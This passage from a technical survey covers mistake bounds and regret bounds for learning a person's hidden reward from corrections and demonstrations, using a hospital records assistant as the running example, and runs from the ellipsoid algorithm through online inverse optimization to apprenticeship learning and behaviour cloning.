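3. The person judges whether the policy, valued by $\theta^* + R$, falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$.
4. If it does, the agent has made a mistake and the person demonstrates the best policy. Otherwise the person does nothing.

The overseer here is a demonstrator who steps in only after a mistake and must notice a serious shortfall but doesn't have to measure it. Amin and colleagues argue that a shortfall the person fails to notice should not count as a mistake. That seems reasonable for clumsy parking, but less so for a leaked file, which does harm whether or not anyone notices.

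### Why one task cannot identify the reward

Suppose the staff refuse an insurer's request for a psychiatric file. They may care a lot about privacy, or only a little but see no benefit in releasing the file. Infinitely many other rewards explain the refusal equally well. If the task has no reward of its own, even a hidden reward of zero everywhere explains it, because every action is then equally good.

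Different tasks involve different trade-offs, so they can rule out some of these explanations. One harmless ambiguity always remains. Amin and colleagues proved that two rewards lead to the same best policies in every possible task exactly when they differ by the same constant in every state. The constant adds equally to the value of every policy, so the agent can fix the reward of one state at zero.

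An agent that faced the same task every day would never learn the reward, but it would not need to, because it could copy the first demonstration. It is harder to make few mistakes when an adversary chooses the tasks.

### The ellipsoid algorithm

In an MDP, the value of a policy is the weighted sum $(\theta^* + R)\cdot x$, where the vector $x$ lists the share of time, discounted for delay, that the policy spends in each state. The same formula works if $x$ lists $d$ features of a decision and $\theta^*$ holds the $d$ weights the person gives them. Suppose ten weights, each between $-1$ and $1$, describe what the hospital's staff care about. Each request offers a few options, such as releasing the file, refusing, or releasing it with names removed. Each option has ten features, whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

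The algorithm maintains an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in $d$ dimensions, that always contains the true weights:

1. Start with a ball of radius $\sqrt{d}$, which contains every possible set of weights.
2. Choose the option that would be best if the centre $c$ of the ellipsoid were the true weights.
3. If the person objects and demonstrates $x^*$ where the agent chose $x$, keep only the weights $\theta$ with $(\theta - c)\cdot(x^* - x) \ge 0$. This cuts the ellipsoid in half through its centre.
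4. Replace the remaining half with the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it.

To prove a mistake bound, first check that the algorithm never discards the true weights. A mistake means that $(\theta^* + R)\cdot(x^* - x) > \varepsilon$. The agent thought $x$ at least as good as $x^*$, so $(c + R)\cdot(x^* - x) \le 0$. Subtracting the second inequality from the first removes $R$:

$$(\theta^* - c)\cdot(x^* - x) > \varepsilon.$$

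The algorithm therefore keeps the half containing the true weights, and it also keeps the weights close to them. Any discarded $\theta$ satisfies $(\theta - c)\cdot(x^* - x) < 0$, and subtracting again gives $(\theta^* - \theta)\cdot(x^* - x) > \varepsilon$. The absolute values of the entries of $x^* - x$ add up to at most 2, so $\theta$ must differ from $\theta^*$ by more than $\varepsilon/2$ in at least one weight. Some of the neighbourhood within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\theta^*$ may lie outside the range of possible weights, but the rest always contains a ball of radius $\varepsilon/4$.

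So the ellipsoid can never become smaller than that ball. By a standard result from linear programming, steps 3 and 4 together multiply its volume by at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$. Volume in $d$ dimensions grows as the $d$th power of the radius, so after $M$ mistakes

$$\frac{M}{2(d+1)} \le d\,\ln\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon/4}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad M \le 2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}.$$

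With $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the staff correct the assistant at most 1,064 times, however many requests it handles. Making the tolerance ten times stricter raises the limit only to about 1,571. The number of weights, $d$, affects the limit much more. In an MDP without features, $d$ is one less than the number of states, so for 1,001 states the limit would be about 14 million corrections.

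### How many corrections are unavoidable

Amin and colleagues also proved that an adversary can force the agent to make on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ mistakes. The adversary draws each weight at random between $-1$ and $1$. Each task involves only one weight, and the agent chooses between an option worth zero and an option worth that weight plus the task reward.

In the first pass through the $d$ weights, the task reward is zero, so the agent has to guess whether each weight is positive and is wrong about half the time. After each guess, it knows the sign. In the second pass, the adversary sets the task reward to $-1/2$ for a positive weight and $+1/2$ for a negative one, so the agent has to guess again and is still wrong about half the time. Each pass halves the interval where a weight may lie, as in the earlier example of cutoffs. But here the game ends once the intervals are about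 as narrow as $\varepsilon$, because a wrong guess then loses too little to count as a mistake.

For $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the constants in the proof guarantee only about five mistakes, so the gap between the two bounds is very wide. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) extends halving to decisions that may have several acceptable answers, and its argument shows that most of this gap comes from the ellipsoid algorithm. In the hospital example, dividing the range of each weight into 40 equal intervals and taking the midpoints gives $40^{10}$ candidate sets of weights. One candidate is within 0.025 of the true value for every weight, so its estimate of the difference between any two options is off by at most 0.05. Each candidate starts with one vote and accepts any option whose value under its weights is within 0.05 of the best. The assistant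 picks the option with the most votes. After a correction, it deletes every candidate that rejects the demonstrated option and doubles the votes of those that accept it but reject the assistant's choice.

The total number of votes never rises, because the assistant's option had at least as many votes as the demonstrated one. The nearly true candidate always accepts the demonstrated option. When the assistant makes a mistake, this candidate must have rejected the assistant's option, since otherwise the loss could not have exceeded 0.1. Its votes therefore double after every mistake. After $M$ mistakes it has $2^M$ votes, which cannot exceed the initial total of $40^{10}$, so the staff make at most 53 corrections. In general this count is at most of order $d\log(d/\varepsilon)$, and with these features it is of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which matches the lower bound. However, the method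 requires a vote among about $10^{16}$ candidates on every request, whereas the ellipsoid algorithm stores one centre and one matrix.

### Who picks the tasks, and how much the person shows

The agent needs far fewer demonstrations if it can choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues give it an artificial environment where the only choices in each state are to stay or to move to a reference state with reward zero. If the person stays in a state, its hidden reward plus its task reward is at least zero; if the person leaves, the sum is at most zero. By adjusting the task rewards, the agent can run a binary search on every state's hidden reward at the same time. Four demonstrations are enough to find every reward to within 0.1, and in general the number needed is of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, regardless of $d$. Each demonstration takes more work than this count suggests, because the person must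 decide whether to stay or leave in every state.

Demonstrating a full policy is a lot to ask of a person. In a more realistic version, the agent acts out a task, and the person objects if some action is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the best one available at that point. The person then takes over from that state and shows a single trajectory (one run of states and actions). If the person started again from the beginning, their run might never reach the state where the agent went wrong. Because a single run depends partly on chance, the algorithm averages a batch of mistakes before each cut. This raises the bound to order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, and the extra factor is of order 100 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

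Like the PAC bounds described earlier, all these bounds ignore losses within the tolerance, which can add up to $\varepsilon T$. The designers can reduce the tolerance cheaply as far as the mathematics is concerned:

| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Most corrections (ellipsoid bound) | Most uncounted loss over 1,000,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,064 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,077 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 3,597 | 1 |

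But the last row requires staff who can spot a shortfall of one millionth. The practical limit on $\varepsilon$ is what people notice.

### Adding up every shortfall

A related line of work does away with the tolerance. In online inverse linear optimization, the learner recommends an option from a menu and then sees which option an expert chose, in every round. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, compare the learner to a medical resident who watches an attending physician choose treatments. The resident never finds out how the physician weighs benefits against side effects, or how bad a different recommendation would have been. With $w^*$ for the expert's hidden weights, $x_t$ for the expert's choice and $\hat x_t$ for the recommendation, the regret is

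$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w^*\cdot(x_t - \hat x_t).$$

The hospital's staff would have to decide all one million requests themselves, at least while the assistant learned. In return, the bound covers every shortfall, including those too small to notice.

Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, explain how the first bound, due to Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider in 2017, came out at order $\sqrt T$. Let $\hat w_t$ be the learner's estimate of the weights, and suppose the learner recommends the best option under that estimate. Define

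$$z_t = (\hat w_t - w^*)\cdot(\hat x_t - x_t).$$

This is the recommendation's shortfall under the expert's weights plus the expert's shortfall under the learner's weights. Neither shortfall can be negative, so the total of the $z_t$ is at least the regret. Since $z_t$ is linear in $\hat w_t$, online gradient descent, a standard method, keeps the total to order $\sqrt T$.

That bound would be hard to improve if an adversary could answer by coin toss, but here one fixed set of weights explains every answer. Sakaue and colleagues use this to reach order $d\log T$. Suppose no $z_t$ exceeds $B$. Because the $z_t$ are never negative, $z_t^2 \le B z_t$. The online Newton step, a method that also tracks how much it has learned in each direction, guarantees for a suitable constant $C$ that

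$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\eta z_t - \eta^2 z_t^2\right) \le C\,d\ln T.$$

With $\eta = 1/(5B)$, the squared term cancels at most a fifth of the first term, so the sum of the $z_t$ is at most of order $B\,d\ln T$. For the hospital, ignoring constants, $d\ln T$ is 138, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt T$.

An earlier method by Gollapudi and others had the same rate, but it tracked a region that gained a boundary each round. Sakaue and colleagues estimate that it needs at least $d^5T^3$ operations per round, which would be $10^{23}$ for the hospital. Their own method needs about $d^2$ operations and a projection, which moves the estimate back into the permitted range.

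They also proved a lower bound of order $d$. In each of the first $d$ rounds, the expert's choice depends on a weight that no earlier round has tested and that is equally likely to be positive or negative. If each round can add a constant amount of regret, the expected total is of order $d$. Many later papers instead require the vector of weights, and every option, to have length at most 1. If the $d$ weights are equally large, each is then at most $1/\sqrt d$, so each round adds less regret and the same construction gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt d$.

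### Removing the logarithm

Cai and colleagues point out that a bound with a factor of $\log T$ puts no limit on the total shortfall as $T$ grows. The average shortfall tends to zero, but the total can keep growing over a resident's career. Gollapudi and others had found a limit independent of $T$, but it grew like $e^{d\ln d}$, where $d$ is the number of weights. For ten weights that is about ten billion, ignoring constants in the exponent, which is too large to be useful to the hospital.

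Several researchers obtained smaller bounds by restricting the options. Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025) assume a gap: every inferior option must be worse than the best option by at least a fixed multiple $\Delta$ of the distance between them. Their bound is proportional to $1/\Delta^2$. Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, object that over a very long run some menus may place the boundary between two options close to the true weights, which can make the gap tiny and the bound huge.

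Oki and Sakaue assume instead that the set of options is M-convex. Roughly, this means that the options are whole-number quantities and that exchanging single units can turn one option into another without leaving the set. Suppose the hospital holds ten kinds of document and each applicant may have exactly three of those available. A choice is best exactly when no single swap improves it, so the best choice depends only on how the staff rank the ten kinds. Every demonstration therefore shows that each document chosen outranks each available document left out. Their simplest algorithm records these pairs and recommends according to any ranking that fits them. Every mistake leads to a demonstration that adds at least one new pair, and there are only 45 pairs, so the assistant makes at most 45 mistakes. This gives regret of order $d^2$, and a more refined algorithm achieves $d\log d$ by computing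 a centre of gravity in each round.

Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, assumes that some set of weights, not necessarily the true one, makes the right option beat every alternative by a margin of at least $\gamma$ in every situation that can arise. This holds for integer linear programs, where the options are whole-number solutions to linear constraints, provided that the best solution is always unique. The online Newton step then has regret of order $d^2$, multiplied by a factor that depends on how widely the quantities range. It also makes only a finite number of mistakes. Finite regret alone does not guarantee this, because a learner could err forever and still have finite regret if its losses shrank fast enough.

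Dewasurendra removed the restrictions on the options in August 2026. A vote at a single tolerance, like the one above, leaves a term proportional to $\varepsilon T$, and the best choice of $\varepsilon$ again gives $d\log T$. So he pooled candidates for every tolerance $\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac18, \dots$ into one vote. Each halving of the tolerance allows about $d$ more mistakes, but those mistakes are half as large, so the total loss converges to order $d$. With ten weights and all vectors of length at most 1, the total is at most about 98. The theorem also limits the number of mistakes of each size. At most 36 can exceed half the largest possible loss, and at most 135 can exceed about a thousandth of it. However, the number of candidates grows as $T$ to a power proportional to $d$.

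In September, Cai and colleagues reached a regret bound of order $d$ with only about $d^2$ operations per round. Like the online Newton step, their algorithm takes shorter steps in directions it has already explored, but its steps shrink faster. With one weight, the step in round $t$ of the older update adds a term of order $1/t$ to the regret bound, and these terms sum to about $\ln T$. Under the new update the terms fall like $1/t^2$, so their sum is finite. For ten weights, the total regret is at most about 208. However, the estimate can move only a limited distance over the algorithm's lifetime, so it could eventually fail to keep up if the staff's values kept changing.

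Later that month Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, matched the lower bound with expected regret of order $\sqrt d$. The constant is $2^{21}$, so the bound for the hospital is about 6.6 million, which is more than the 2 million that is the largest possible regret over a million requests. In October, Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026) gave a useful bound in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*. Cai and colleagues' algorithm never undoes a shortening of its steps, so it has to be cautious. The new algorithm cancels a shortening once the estimate has moved far enough in that direction. Its regret is below $13\sqrt d$ for every $T$, or about 40 for the hospital, against a lower bound of about 3. An automated system built on Google's Gemini 4 model found the proof, and the proof assistant Lean has verified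 it.

The table lists the main results. The works do not all scale weights and options the same way, so the rates are only roughly comparable. All the methods must search the current menu for a good option.

| Work | Assumption about the options | Growth of total regret | Other computation per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakaue and colleagues | None | $d\log T$ | About $d^2$, plus a projection |
| Oki and Sakaue | M-convex | $d\log d$ | A centre of gravity |
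| Kitaoka | Integer program with a unique best option | $d^2$, times a factor for range | About $d^2$ plus a projection, after mistakes only |
| Dewasurendra | None | $d$ | $T$ to a power of order $d$ |
| Cai and colleagues | None | $d$ | About $d^2$ |
| Sakaue | None | $\sqrt d$ | No polynomial bound |
| Gupta and colleagues | None | $\sqrt d$ | About $d^2\log T$ on average |

These guarantees still require a hidden reward that is linear in known features and does not change. Most also require an expert who always picks the best option, although Cai and colleagues require only that the expert never does worse than the learner.

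### Making no more mistakes without knowing the reward

None of these bounds requires the learner to find the true weights. Suppose that in every request so far, the harm to privacy has equalled the legal risk. Only the sum of the two weights has affected the staff's choices, so the assistant could give all the weight to legal risk and still be right every time. If the law changes so that a release can be legal but invasive, the assistant may start making mistakes. As with halving, the bounds cover these late mistakes only while the staff keep correcting the assistant.

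Some methods do not estimate the person's weights at all. Cai and colleagues call a learner proper if it commits to a set of weights before seeing the menu and then recommends the best option under them. Dewasurendra's vote is improper, and its recommendation need not be the best option under any single set of weights. A hospital that wanted to inspect what its assistant had learned would need a proper learner, and even then the weights might be wrong in ways no past decision had revealed.

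If the agent identified the reward, the staff could stop supervising it. Amin and colleagues proved that if no possible task could make the ellipsoid algorithm err again, the centre of its ellipsoid is within $\varepsilon$ of the true weights. But the agent cannot make this happen when someone else chooses the tasks, and a long run without mistakes does not show that it has happened.

They also studied a compromise in which the options stay fixed but the agent chooses the task reward. The agent sets the task reward to the negative of its current estimate, so that all options look equally good to it. Any clear preference the person then shows must come from an error in the estimate. After on the order of $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$ tasks, the agent can find the weights to an accuracy that depends on how much the options differ in every direction. If privacy and legal risk are equal in every available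 option, no task reward can separate their weights.

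## Learning from demonstrations when the reward is built from known features

The hospital's staff could also teach the assistant in advance, by handling requests themselves while it records the results. Abbeel and Ng (2004) studied this approach in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They also assume that the person's reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. Their algorithm repeatedly estimates the weights, but its guarantee holds even if it never finds the true ones. It looks for a policy with nearly the same feature totals as the demonstrator, because such a policy earns nearly the same reward whatever the weights are.

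### Matching feature totals

Suppose ten features, each between 0 and 1, describe the situation after every decision. One might measure how much of a patient's history outsiders have seen, and another how long a treatment has waited for a file. An episode is one applicant's series of requests, and a discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$ makes each step count 10 per cent less than the one before. A feature's total over an episode is then at most $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$. If $\phi(s)$ lists the features of state $s$, the expected totals under a policy $\pi$ are

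$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\right].$$

With true weights $w^*$, the policy's value is $w^*\cdot\mu(\pi)$. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the vector of weights also has length at most 1. If the assistant's totals are within distance $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's totals $\mu_E$, then

$$|w^*\cdot\mu(\pi) - w^*\cdot\mu_E| \le \|w^*\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\| \le \varepsilon.$$

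To find such a policy, the algorithm needs a model of how actions change the state. It then works as follows:

1. Average the feature totals over the demonstrations to estimate $\mu_E$.
2. Start with any policy and compute its totals.
3. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
4. If that margin is at most $\varepsilon$, stop.
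5. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 3.

The assistant then picks one policy from the list at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities that bring the average totals as close as possible to the demonstrator's.

To see why this works, picture each policy's totals as a point in ten-dimensional space. The margin in step 3 equals the distance $D$ from the demonstrator's point to the nearest mixture of the policies found so far, and the weights point from that mixture towards the demonstrator. The best policy for those weights lies at least as far in that direction as the demonstrator does, so a line from the old mixture to the new policy passes closer to the demonstrator. No two points are more than $L = \sqrt{k}/(1-\gamma)$ apart, where $k$ is the number of features. By trigonometry, each iteration therefore multiplies the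 distance by at most $L/\sqrt{L^2+D^2}$. Abbeel and Ng's first theorem follows: the algorithm stops after at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

iterations.

A mixture can match the staff's totals without behaving like the staff in any single episode. For example, a policy that releases almost everything might handle half the applicants, while one that releases almost nothing handles the rest. Under a linear reward, this mixture has the same value as a moderate policy with the same totals, though patients might not consider the two equally good. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designers could instead inspect the policies and choose one. At least one policy on the list comes within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's value under the true weights, and the designers need to inspect at most $k+1$ of them.

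### How many demonstrations

The second theorem allows for error in estimating $\mu_E$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the assistant's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's if the number of demonstrated episodes is at least

$$m = \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

For $k = 10$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is $200{,}000 \times \ln 400$, or about 1.2 million episodes. If the discount means each request has a 90 per cent chance of leading to another, an episode averages ten requests. The assistant's million requests are then 100,000 episodes, so the staff would have to demonstrate about twelve times as much work as they wanted to hand over.

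The formula is very conservative. The proof allots half of $\varepsilon$ to the estimation error, measured as a Euclidean distance, so it requires each total to be accurate to within $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{k})$. But because the weights add up to at most 1, an accuracy of $\varepsilon/2$ per total is enough to estimate the demonstrator's value under every possible set of weights. That alone would reduce the count by a factor of $k$, to about 120,000. Hoeffding's inequality also allows for totals that vary between 0 and 10 from one episode to the next. If they typically differed from their average by only 1, the count would fall by another factor of about 25, to roughly 5,000.

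Even that may be more than the assistant needs, because a rough estimate of the totals can still produce good behaviour. On a simulated grid with 64 features, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrations. In a driving simulator with 15 features, they gave it a single two-minute demonstration of each of five driving styles, ran 30 iterations and chose a policy by inspection. The learned policies reproduced every style, including that of a driver who tried to hit other cars, but the match was loose. That driver spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane, while the learned policy spent 32 per cent there. The experiment shows that the method can capture a style from very little data, but it doesn't show that so little data would be enough to ensure a tolerance as small as 0.1.

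### Apprenticeship as a game

Matching a demonstrator means matching the demonstrator's faults. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed this limitation by treating the problem as a game between the assistant, which chooses a policy, and an adversary, who chooses the weights. The adversary tries to make the assistant look as bad as possible compared with the demonstrator. The designers must know whether each feature is good or bad, and they reverse the bad ones so that every weight is at least zero. The features now range from $-1$ to 1 and the weights add up to exactly 1. The value of the game is

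$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\min_{w}\;\big[w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu_E\big],$$

where $\psi$ ranges over mixtures of policies.

This value is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the adversary chooses first. The assistant can then play the best policy for the adversary's weights, which is at least as good as the demonstrator's.

To solve the game, Syed and Schapire use Hedge as the adversary, with the $k$ features in place of the rules. In each iteration, the assistant computes the best policy $\pi_t$ for the current weights $w_t$. Let $a_{i,t}$ be the policy's advantage on feature $i$, meaning its total on that feature minus the demonstrator's. This advantage serves as the loss in Hedge, so weight moves towards the features on which the assistant does worst. After $T$ iterations, the assistant mixes all its policies in equal shares.

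The regret bound enters the proof at this point. Hedge's average loss exceeds that of the best single feature by at most its average regret $\rho_T$:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_{i,t}\,a_{i,t} \;\le\; \min_i \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{i,t} + \rho_T.$$

The left side is at least $v^*$, because each $\pi_t$ is the best reply to $w_t$. The minimum on the right is the mixture's advantage on its worst feature, which cannot exceed its advantage under the true weights. Writing $V$ for value under the true weights, and leaving estimation errors aside,

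$$V(\psi) \ge V(\pi_E) + v^* - \rho_T, \qquad \rho_T \le \frac{4}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2T}}.$$

For a given accuracy, the number of iterations therefore grows only as $\ln k$. The table uses the constants in the two proofs, with the same $\gamma$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as before.

| | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations, Abbeel and Ng | 5.2 million | 700 million |
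| Iterations, Syed and Schapire | 0.93 million | 2.8 million |
| Demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| Demonstrations, Syed and Schapire | 1.1 million | 1.9 million |

The iterations take computer time rather than staff time. Syed and Schapire believe the older algorithm also needs no more demonstrations than theirs, so the advantages of their algorithm are that it takes less computation and may outperform the demonstrator.

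The assistant is certain to beat the demonstrator when $v^*$ is positive, which happens when some mixture of policies does better than the demonstrator on every feature. In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, one demonstrator drove slowly, left the road and hit other cars about twice a second. Abbeel and Ng's method copied all of this behavior, while Syed and Schapire's method drove at medium speed without a collision. It did equally well without a demonstrator, by choosing the best policy for the worst possible weights.

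These gains depend on knowing the sign of each feature, which can be unclear. Hospital staff might approve of releasing a discharge letter to a relative in one family and disapprove in another. If the designers are unsure of a sign, they can include both the feature and its negative, but the assistant must then match the demonstrator on that feature, and $v^*$ falls to zero. If they get a sign wrong, the true weights lie outside the set that the adversary can choose from, so the guarantee no longer applies.

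### A demonstrator who steps in when needed

So far the assistant has known how its actions change the state. Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues (2010), in *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes*, dropped this assumption and counted how often a demonstrator must step in. After the agent acts for an episode, a demonstrator who believes a better policy was available shows a complete run from the same starting state. The agent sees the reward of every step, so it doesn't have to infer what the person values. The count includes only demonstrations from a policy worth over $\varepsilon$ more than the agent's own.

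The result depends on how well the agent can predict transitions and rewards. An ordinary mistake-bounded learner always makes a prediction and finds out when it was wrong. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, proposed a stricter model called KWIK. In each round, a KWIK learner either makes a prediction or says "I don't know", which counts as a query, and then sees the answer, possibly with noise. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every prediction must be within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, and the number of queries must stay below a fixed limit $B(\varepsilon,\delta)$. As with halving, an adversary may choose the cases, and some rule in the class must be correct.

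Any KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bounded learner with the same limit if it guesses instead of asking. But a KWIK learner can need far more queries than a mistake-bounded learner makes mistakes. With the earlier class of 1,024 rules that each approve a different record, a learner that may guess makes at most one mistake. A KWIK learner cannot risk that mistake, so it has to ask about each new record, up to 1,023 times. Li and colleagues give an example with a larger gap, in which the right answer is "approve" only if certain conditions all hold, and the learner does not know which of $n$ possible conditions matter. Guessing "refuse" when in doubt leads to at most $n+1$ mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ queries. For 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million queries.

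An agent that learns alone may still need the stricter KWIK model. Li and colleagues describe a traveller who can take one of three routes, with true costs of 12, 13 and 15. After trying the second, the traveller guesses weights that fit what it has seen and estimates the costs as 14, 13 and 14. It therefore keeps taking the second route and never discovers its error. A KWIK learner would recognise that its data do not determine the cost of the first route, and would try it.

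Walsh and colleagues proved that with a demonstrator, a mistake bound is enough. Suppose the agent's model predicts transitions and rewards with a limited number of mistakes, and the agent always follows the plan that looks best in its model. One of three things then happens in each episode:

- The agent is likely to reach a situation that its model predicts wrongly.
- The agent does nearly as well as the demonstrator.
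- The demonstrator's run is likely to pass through a situation that the model predicts wrongly.

If the model were accurate for both the agent's plan and the demonstrator's, the agent would have preferred the demonstrator's plan whenever it was clearly better. The first and third outcomes correct the model, so both these outcomes and useful demonstrations can occur only a limited number of times.

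A demonstrator can exponentially reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. Suppose a lock on an emergency archive has 20 switches and opens only when the relevant ones are set correctly. An agent working alone might have to try about a million settings. With a demonstrator, it can copy the first successful setting and assume that every switch matters. Each further demonstration it needs must show that at least one switch is irrelevant, so about 20 are enough. In an experiment with a small wheeled robot, Walsh and colleagues needed five demonstrations, or ten when the robot also had to learn how walls affected its movements.

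The bound limits the demonstrator's workload but not the harm done in the meantime. An agent that relies on a mistake-bounded model acts on its guesses, whereas a KWIK learner asks first. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, 2011) later replaced the mistake-bounded learners with ones that combine the mistake-bound and KWIK models.

### Lower bounds when only features are visible

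Demonstrations sometimes show results but not actions. A video of a car shows its movements but not how the driver used the pedals, and a hospital's statistics might record delays and disclosures but not the decisions behind them. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) studies a learner that sees only feature vectors sampled from the demonstrator's behaviour. In the paper, $H$ stands for $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon of a discounted problem.

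They proved that if the weights have length at most 1, the learner needs on the order of $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples in the worst case, even if it knows exactly how every action changes the state. The proof uses a good state and a bad state, with a demonstrator who spends only slightly more than half the time in the good one. The learner must work out which state the demonstrator prefers. A loss of $\varepsilon/H$ per step adds up to $\varepsilon$ over $H$ steps, so the preference can be as faint as about $\varepsilon/H$. Detecting it is like finding which way a coin is biased, which takes about $(H/\varepsilon)^2$ tosses. With $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 samples, ignoring constants. Abbeel and Ng's count of demonstrations grows at the same rate in $H$ and $\varepsilon$. Better algorithms can therefore improve the constants and the dependence on $k$, but halving $\varepsilon$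 will still take four times as much data.

A second lower bound applies when the learner does not know how actions change the state. Even with unlimited samples, it must interact with the environment on the order of $dH^2/\varepsilon^2$ times, where $d$ is the number of features that describe rewards and transitions. In the proof, the learner knows which state is good, but only one action slightly raises its chance of staying there. The samples don't identify that action, so the learner has to try actions to find it. Learning from records alone is therefore impossible in this setting. With $d = 10$, the hospital would need about 100,000 trial decisions, which could harm real patients unless it had a reliable simulator.

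Moulin and colleagues also gave an algorithm that needs no more samples than the lower bound, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Like Syed and Schapire's, it rests on regret bounds. Let $\lambda_k$ be the average features of the learner's policy in episode $k$, $\lambda_E$ those of the demonstrator, and $w_k$ the learner's current weights. Then

$$w^*\cdot(\lambda_E-\lambda_k) = w_k\cdot(\lambda_E-\lambda_k) + (w_k-w^*)\cdot(\lambda_k-\lambda_E).$$

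Summed over the episodes, the first term on the right is the regret of an algorithm that chooses policies while the reward keeps changing, and the second is the regret of an algorithm that chooses weights. If both regrets are sublinear, the average shortfall tends to zero, apart from the error in estimating $\lambda_E$. The number of interactions may still be up to $d^2H^{5/2}$ times higher than necessary, or about 32,000 times when $d$ and $H$ are both 10.

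### When the features leave something out

Suppose applicants ask for 100 patients' home addresses. The staff release 95 and refuse five, because those five applicants are violent former partners of the patients. If no feature distinguishes these five requests from the others, an assistant that refuses five requests at random has the same expected feature totals as the staff. A check of those totals would not detect that the assistant would send nearly all of the five dangerous applicants the address they wanted.

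The theorems cover missing features only if their effect on the reward is small. If the best weighted sum of the listed features can differ from the true reward by up to $\eta$ in a state, Syed and Schapire's analysis adds $2\eta/(1-\gamma)$ to the possible loss. Abbeel and Ng describe a similar effect. In the hospital example, an $\eta$ of 0.005, or half a per cent of the largest possible reward per step, adds 0.1, which is the entire tolerance. Further demonstrations cannot reduce this loss. Syed and Schapire's method may be more vulnerable to missing features in practice, because it is designed to depart from the demonstrator wherever the listed features suggest an improvement, and the demonstrator may have had a reason that those features don't capture.

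Designers can guard against omissions by listing more features. Under Syed and Schapire's formula, going from ten features to 10,000 only about doubles the number of demonstrations needed. But the weights must add up to 1, so if the reward depends on many features, each weight is small and $\varepsilon$ must shrink too. Abbeel and Ng point out that a separate feature for every combination of state and action could represent any reward. The assistant would then have to match how often the staff take each action in each state, which amounts to copying them.

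For some tasks, nobody can write down a suitable list of reward features. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, by Joshi, Li and colleagues, treats fine-tuning language models on correct answers as apprenticeship learning. A question may have many acceptable answers, the demonstrator gives only some of them, and the learner never observes a reward. Developers have no agreed set of features whose weighted sum measures how good an answer is, so they usually train the model to imitate the answers directly.

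## Copying a demonstrator's actions, with and without live correction

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to imitate a demonstrator. Developers record what the demonstrator did in each situation and train a model to predict the action, much as they would train it to label photographs. They don't need a list of reward features. But the model's actions affect which situations it faces next, and the recordings cover only the situations that the demonstrator's actions led to.

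Suppose the hospital's million requests come from 1,000 clinical studies, each asking for $H = 1{,}000$ files, one after another. The staff never let a study collect a combination of files that would reveal who the patients are. If the assistant releases even one wrong file, the study then holds a combination that appears in none of the recordings, so the assistant has no example to copy.

### How small errors compound

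Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of copying can grow with the square of the task's length. Let $\varepsilon$ be the rate at which the assistant departs from the staff's choices, measured on the situations that the staff's own decisions produce. Suppose that the staff are deterministic, meaning that they always do the same thing in the same situation, and that each decision can lose at most 1. Over $H$ decisions, the chance of at least one departure is at most $\varepsilon H$. If there is none, the assistant has done exactly what the staff would have done. If there is one, it can lose at most $H$. The expected loss is therefore at most

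$$\min\{H,\ \varepsilon H^2\}.$$

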